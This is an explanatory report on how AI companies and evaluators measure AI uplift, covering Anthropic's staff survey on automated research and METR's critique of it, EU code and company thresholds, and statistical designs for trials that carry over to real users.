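Companies sometimes base an inability argument on a survey instead of a trial. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

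METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey in detail. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five and said they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four then gave the lowest answer. The fifth never directly said the model fell short, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing reply as a negative one.

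METR considered the coarse answer options a significant problem and the small sample only a minor one. The 15 remaining employees would all have ticked the same box whether they put the chance at 40% or 0.1%, but only the lower estimate supports a claim of very low risk. Surveying 160 people with the same options would have left the same doubt. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

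The survey's framing may have pushed answers downwards. Its introduction described it to staff as one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Contacting only the employees whose answers implied more risk could also have lowered the estimates, though METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on those employees.

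METR also doubted that staff could answer accurately, however Anthropic worded the question. Developers in METR's first trial had been wrong about whether AI sped them up, and the survey asked staff to judge something harder, which was what a fairly new model could do after three months of improvements. Unlike students standing in for attackers, these employees belonged to the right population, but that did not make their forecasts reliable.

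Even accurate answers would not have been enough, because AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers. In METR's example, AI does all the programming, runs all the experiments and analyses the results, while people only choose the research direction.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the report. Much of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so it could not have supported the decision to release.

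Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. METR wants to remove that right from future agreements. Anthropic (2026) had itself acknowledged part of the problem in a February update to its safety policy page, writing that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### What the EU code and STREAM require

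The European Union's rules directly address external validity. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the part on safety and security. The Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that it would start enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026.

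The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models. It requires a company's evaluations in a full risk assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has external validity if its results are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company might show this by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world.

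The definition concerns the model's behaviour and does not mention trial participants. However, companies must also get at least as much capability out of a model as the relevant attackers could. If those attackers are experienced AI users, a trial of volunteers with a few hours' training would arguably not meet that requirement.

Under the code, a company that claims a new model is as safe as an older one must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty such as measurement error, but the code does not specify how wide. It also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, from design to analysis. Active Site's volunteers had up to 39 laboratory sessions, which at one per working day would take almost twice that minimum, without counting design or analysis.

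*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers how companies report evaluations, not how well they conduct them. Its first version is a checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks, with only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. A company following it would state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out before it drew its conclusions. It would also report how uncertain the scores are, how it recruited any people whose scores it compares with the model's, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

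In uplift trials, the checklist's items on recruitment and disagreement would help readers judge whether participants resemble attackers. A company could follow the whole checklist and still test the wrong people, but readers would be able to see that it had.

### Thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies define their own thresholds. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets separate thresholds for known weapons, new weapons and automated research. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has "High" and "Critical" levels. The OpenAI rows below use the wording of the High level as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

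| Threshold | Who uses the model | What the model provides | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining weapons and using them | No baseline stated |
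| Anthropic: new chemical or biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | A substitute for a rare, world-leading specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI: self-improvement | OpenAI's own researchers | The equivalent of a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant for each | The same researchers in 2024 |
| Anthropic: automated research | Anthropic's own researchers | A replacement for all of them at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress | For the doubling, the pace without significant help from AI |

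The populations in this table differ so much that no single trial could cover them. A trial of undergraduates could inform the thresholds for novices but would provide little evidence about a funded team of PhDs. Recruiting several such teams for months would be extremely expensive.

Uplift estimates depend on the baseline as much as on the participants. If each trial's control group uses the previous year's models, five successive models could each add 4 percentage points to novices' chance of success, and each trial would show only a small gain despite a total increase of 20 points. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem in principle, but researchers would have to keep control groups from using several years of AI products and AI-written web pages.

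Anthropic's research threshold concerns the pace of progress, so an uplift estimate for staff can't show by itself whether the company has crossed it. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, which multiplies their combined effect by 9. At double that pace, two years of progress would happen in one, multiplying the combined effect by 81.

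Words such as "meaningful" and "significant" leave room for judgement. Goemans and colleagues defend qualitative limits on overall risk because nobody can yet measure that risk reliably, and a numerical limit would seem more precise than it is. But qualitative limits let a company decide what counts as significant after seeing the result. Amazon's study of weapons planning avoided this problem by using a numerical rule.

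Crossing a threshold doesn't always require a company to stop. Anthropic's policy says developers should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it unilaterally. Anthropic does commit to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do.

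### After inability arguments fail

Inability arguments have become harder to make as models have improved. OpenAI rated the cyber capabilities of earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High, but later announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. In August 2026, Anthropic still considered the risk from automated research low. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that the company was less confident than before because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models.

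Three months later, Anthropic determined that it had met its research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which the company based this on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models. The document released with Claude Mythos 5.2 a day earlier had said that this model did not meet the threshold, but that the assessment was uncertain.

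Once a company can no longer argue that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, the safety case depends on safeguards, which can fail in ways an uplift trial would not detect. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. A trial with the safeguards switched off would show how much such a gap could matter, but not how likely it was.

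### Trials or benchmarks

Uplift trials may be too slow and too narrow for deciding whether to release a model. They cost a lot, cover few tasks, and often publish results after companies have replaced the models tested. Companies can run automated benchmarks on every new model within days. Goemans and colleagues add that an attacker with some technical skill might build an agent that does more than the attacker could by chatting with the model, and that automated tests can cover this case.

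A benchmark measures the model's performance without human users. In the computer-based biology trial, models often did better alone than with novices using them, so a benchmark score would have overstated what those novices could do. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of reliable data on human uplift makes an inability argument less credible.

A low benchmark score is more informative than a high one. If a model fails simple questions about a procedure even with good prompting and tools, it probably can't teach a novice to carry it out. A high score shows only that the model has the knowledge, and a trial is the better way to find out whether people can use it. Benchmarks are therefore most useful for inability arguments about weaker models, and trials matter more as scores approach the maximum.

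The choice also depends on the kind of attack. Automated tests work better for hacking, which an agent can now do alone, than for growing a virus, which still requires a person to do the lab work.

Real misuse offers a check on both methods. In a September 2026 report on detected misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) tried to estimate how much AI had increased the speed, scale and depth of attackers' work. Because these cases involve real attackers, the estimates don't depend on volunteers resembling them. But the company can study only the misuse it detects, attackers were not randomly assigned access to AI, and the evidence arrives after the model is in use.

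## Study designs that test whether a result carries over

A careful uplift trial can also take months or years from design to publication, and in that time the AI tool, its users and the control group can all change.

### Changing tools, users and control groups

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the revised report of the interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies, lists nine problems with such studies and rates how specific each is to language models. Only one problem gets the highest rating, which is that the tool may change during the study without the researchers knowing. The interviewees are self-selected too, since only 16 of the 53 people approached agreed to take part. Only one of the 16 works at an AI company, so the list may miss problems known mainly inside such companies.

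An update that reaches every participant at once still allows a fair comparison between the groups, but it changes what the trial measures. If a coding assistant saves developers 10% of their time in each of the first two months and, after an update, 40% in the third, the average saving over the trial is 20%, which is true of neither version. Updating some participants before others is worse, because people in the same group then have different tools.

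Users also improve over time, so a trial with newly trained volunteers doesn't show how well people will do a few years after a model's launch. Researchers could estimate this better by randomly assigning some participants to practise for several months before the test. If people with 4 hours of practice gained 5 points and people with 40 hours gained 12, the first figure would be too low for experienced users. The trial would still miss any gains from methods discovered later.

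If researchers repeat a trial later with newer models, they can't tell whether better models or more experienced users changed the results, because the new participants will have used AI more by then. To separate the two effects, they would have to test the old and new models at the same time, on similar people.

AI reaches control groups through ordinary software such as search engines and word processors. Suppose AI raises output by 30%. If 40% of the control group use it anyway, that group's average output rises by 12%, and the trial shows a gain of only 16% (1.30 / 1.12 − 1).

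The interviewees suggested monitoring the control group, lending participants laptops with restricted internet access, and letting people admit after the study that they had used AI, without losing their pay. Researchers could then exclude those who confessed. But this can bias the comparison, because it removes keen AI users from the control group and not from the treatment group. Paskov and colleagues also note that rewarding good results makes volunteers more like motivated attackers but gives the control group more reason to cheat.

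Even a control group that doesn't use AI may not show how people worked before AI. *Cyborg evals*, a post on measuring people and AI together, argues that engineers who have come to depend on language models are now slower without them than engineers used to be. In its example, a task that took 8 hours in 2024 now takes 20 without AI. If the task takes 4 hours with AI, the gain is fivefold compared with working without AI today, but only twofold compared with 2024. The fivefold figure is relevant to a firm that might lose access to AI, while the twofold figure is relevant to a firm asking what it has gained by adopting AI.

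### Keeping the keenest users in the trial

After its second developer trial lost many keen AI users, METR listed several possible design changes, including shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay. A developer who won't spend half of each month working without AI for $50 an hour might do so for two days at $200 an hour. But two days is too short for people to learn much or reorganise their work, and it excludes projects that take weeks.

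Higher pay can also reveal something about the people who still refuse, if researchers randomly vary how much they offer. Say 40% of developers join at the lower rate and gain 5% on average, while 60% join at the higher rate and gain 10%. If everyone who accepts the lower rate would also accept the higher one, the extra 20% of developers must gain

(0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5) / 0.2 = 20%

This would suggest that the 40% who refuse even the higher rate benefit more still from AI. The calculation assumes that the pay itself doesn't change how much AI helps.

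Researchers can also randomise by person, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, and those with AI can rearrange their work around it, which allows researchers to measure the uplift in value. However, METR expects more people to refuse to take part under this design, since a keen user risks going without AI for the whole trial.

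Randomising people rather than tasks also makes the estimate less precise. Researchers who randomise tasks can compare each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it, whereas randomising people adds differences in speed between developers to the chance error. Suppose 60 developers complete 14 tasks each, and the logarithm of task time has a standard deviation of 0.8 within each developer's work and 0.5 between developers' averages. The confidence interval would be about two and a half times as wide with people randomised as with tasks randomised, and matching the precision of the task-level trial would take nearly 390 developers.

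In some settings, randomising individuals is not enough, because colleagues who share prompts or finished work spread the effect of AI to the control group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomisation to fit how participants affect each other, which in an office may mean randomising teams. Sixty people in ten teams would then give only ten units to compare.

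### Rollouts, more sites and better samples

Companies often introduce a tool in stages because they can't give it to everyone at once. One interviewee called these phased rollouts an underused and inexpensive source of evidence, and the customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues used one. They cover the staff who will use the tool, including those who would never volunteer for a trial, and nobody has to give up AI they already have.

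Comparing teams that have the tool with teams still waiting for it is less reliable if managers give it first to the teams they expect to benefit most. Choosing the order by lottery would solve this with little extra effort. But the comparison ends when the last team gets the tool, so a three-month rollout provides little evidence about the effect after a year. It also covers only one company, which had already decided to buy the tool.

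Studying more companies helps because effects vary between sites. The reanalysis of METR's first trial, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, shows how much uncertainty this variation could add to a single result. If s is the standard deviation of the true effect between sites, e is the chance error at each site and k is the number of sites, the standard error of the average is

√((s² + e²) / k)

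If s is 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, close to the typical value for economic trials, and e is 0.2, ten sites give a standard error of 0.11. A single site with ten times as many participants would have far less chance error, but its standard error as a guide to other sites would still be 0.31. With ten sites, the 95% interval would run from the estimate divided by about 1.25 to the estimate multiplied by about 1.25. With one site, that factor would be about 1.8.

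The formula assumes that the sites are a random sample of the sites the result will be applied to. Opower's first ten sites were not a random sample, and predictions based on them were too high for later sites. Researchers therefore need to approach a random selection of firms, including reluctant ones, and record which refuse.

Within each firm, researchers can invite a random sample of staff instead of advertising for volunteers. Recruiting from the target population isn't always possible. One interviewee studying legal work used law students because lawyers' time cost too much, and nobody can draw a random sample of attackers. Interviewees also suggested sorting participants by AI experience before randomising, so that both groups have a similar mix. This makes the comparison fairer and shows whether experience matters, but it doesn't remove other differences between law students and lawyers.

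### METR's comparison of two AI models

The interviewees also wanted AI companies to guarantee researchers access to a fixed version of a model. This would keep the model the same throughout a trial, although the product people use might have changed by the time the results appeared. Researchers could also retest an old model alongside its successor.

METR piloted a comparison of this kind, which Bravansky and Mahamud describe in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose) run faster.

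People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. METR published the pilot on 30 November as a research note, a format for unpolished work that gets less review than its main research.

The design avoids two problems that damaged METR's second developer trial. Nobody had to work without AI, so keen users had less reason to refuse to take part. METR also set the task, so participants couldn't withhold the work on which AI would help most. Some people may still dislike going back to an older model, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than working without AI.

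However, the pilot measures only the gain from switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, so the same result could reflect different total gains over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down as much as AI slowed the developers in METR's first trial, Fable 5 would make them only about 1.5 times as fast.

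Researchers could estimate a longer-term gain by multiplying the gains measured between successive models. They would need similar people and tasks each time, which becomes harder as new models make old tasks trivial. Errors would also accumulate. If the 95% interval for one step extends by a factor of 1.5 either way, the interval for four independent steps extends by a factor of about 2.2. Regular comparisons would still be useful to forecasters. In the AI Futures Project's simplified model, the growth rate of uplift affects the forecast date more than its current level does.

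The 1.8-fold figure also doesn't measure how much better the finished work was. People with Fable 5 may have ended the day with a script only slightly faster than the others' if progress slows sharply after four hours, or with a much faster one if they kept finding improvements. An employer with a fixed deadline cares more about how much better the work is at that deadline than about how much earlier one group reached a given standard.

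The task has one numerical score, and AI companies have strong incentives to train models on work that is easy to score. A newer model's advantage is therefore probably larger on this task than in choosing a research question or interpreting a confusing result. The pilot is more relevant to AI researchers than a toy web server would be, because they do optimise code, but that is only part of their job. The pilot is also limited to eight active hours, so it misses whatever people would learn about Fable 5 over several weeks.

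### Checking comparisons of adopters with non-adopters

Without a trial, researchers have to compare people who chose a tool with people who didn't, and adjust for the differences they can record. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) tests how well this works. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random 2.6% of the computers in one sample. In a separate but similar sample, the users of 4.5% of the computers had turned it on themselves. Young and Dillon could therefore check the adjusted comparison against an experiment on the same feature in the same two weeks.

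The users who turned the feature on were early adopters who used their computers more often and more intensively than others. That heavier use could affect performance with or without the feature. Microsoft has not revealed what the feature does, so the data are not direct evidence about AI or productivity.

Young and Dillon removed all the selection bias from their estimate for a general measure of the computer's performance, and it matched the experiment's result. But no method came close for the outcome that the feature was designed to change. Their best estimate was a 54% fall in the probability of that outcome, while the true fall was 43%. That estimate barely differed from the raw comparison of adopters with non-adopters.

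Young and Dillon think the records lacked some trait that affected both adoption and the targeted outcome. The facts Microsoft routinely collects about computers and their users seem enough to explain general performance. Among computers with the feature, however, those facts predicted the targeted outcome barely better than guessing. An AI company's records could have the same weakness if they show how often people use a product but not why they adopted it.

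For the comparison that succeeded, Young and Dillon dropped 32% of the computers, mostly ones whose users were so unlikely to adopt the feature that few similar adopters existed. This improved the comparison but left out many of the people to whom a company might later want to extend the result. The choice of statistical model also mattered, since machine-learning models with poorly chosen settings gave estimates as biased as the raw comparison.

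A standard check on the estimates was misleading because it made the correct estimate look less reliable than the biased one. The check calculates how strongly an unrecorded trait would have to be related to both adoption and the outcome to reduce the estimated effect to zero. The trait would need to explain only 1.3% of the remaining variation in both adoption and the outcome for the general outcome, where the estimate was correct, and about 75% for the targeted outcome, where it was biased.

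The check correctly indicated that the feature had a real effect on the targeted outcome, because an effect that large is hard to explain away entirely. But it couldn't show that the estimate was a quarter too large. Young and Dillon recommend also testing against other values, such as the cost of the treatment. An employer who needs a 5% gain to cover the price of AI licences should therefore ask how much hidden bias would bring the estimate down to 5% rather than zero.

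The comparison of adopters with non-adopters was better at ranking groups of computers than at estimating the effect on each.

| Group of computers | Fall in the experiment | Estimated fall from voluntary adoption | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect | 46 points | 56 points | 22% |
| Smallest effect | 23 points | 41 points | 83% |

A company could use the ranking to decide where to send a limited number of licences, but its predictions of the benefit to everyone else would be badly wrong, because the overestimate was proportionally much larger for the group affected least. These figures come from one feature and one outcome, so other products may not show the same pattern.

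### Reporting who and what the trial left out

Readers can largely judge for themselves whether a result carries over if researchers publish how they recruited participants, including both how many people they invited and how many took part. Suppose 60% of those invited at a firm join a trial and gain 10% on average. If the rest could plausibly average anything from a 10% loss to a 40% gain, the average for everyone invited lies between 2% and 22%. If 95% took part, the same assumptions would narrow the range to between 9% and 11.5%.

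People's reasons for refusing to join a trial also help readers judge how its results are biased. If a report gives only the total number of refusals, readers can't tell whether the trial mostly lost people who won't give up AI or people who have no use for it, so they can't tell the direction of the bias.

The most useful figure to collect about tasks withheld from a trial is the share of working time they would have taken. A trial in which 40% of developers withhold some tasks could be missing 2% of all the work, if each of them withholds 5% of their own, or 20%, if each withholds half. Researchers could ask participants to list all their planned work before choosing what to submit, then offer them extra pay to include a random selection of the withheld tasks. The results for those tasks would show whether AI helps more with them or whether people only expect it to.

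Readers also need an effect estimate and an interval for each subgroup to reweight the results to a different population. The most useful subgroups are probably those defined by earlier AI use, skill and type of work, and researchers should choose them before seeing the results. Many trials are too small for this. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, so a subgroup containing a fifth of them would have about 11 people each in the treatment and control groups.

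Stricter statistical standards would make the shortage worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the threshold for a new causal claim at p = 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. A trial would need about 70% more participants to have the same chance of detecting an effect. The stricter threshold would reduce false positives, but it might also push researchers towards whoever is easiest to recruit. A smaller trial of typical users that reports its uncertainty accurately may be more useful than a larger trial of people who don't represent them.

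One interviewee complained that the documents AI companies publish with new models often leave basic details unclear, such as whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice test or planned a whole project. Under the trial guidelines, researchers should specify the people, tasks, organisations and AI systems to which they expect a result to apply, and what further evidence would justify applying it more widely. Readers also need to know the exact model version and which tools the control group could use.

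Three of the 16 studies covered in the interviews will probably never be published, for security or commercial reasons. If companies are more willing to publish reassuring results, the public record will be biased even if every published trial is sound. The interviewees proposed giving sensitive details to a restricted group of reviewers and publishing a less detailed account. For a trial of weapons planning, researchers could still publish how many people they invited, how many refused and how much practice with AI the participants had, since none of those facts would help an attacker.
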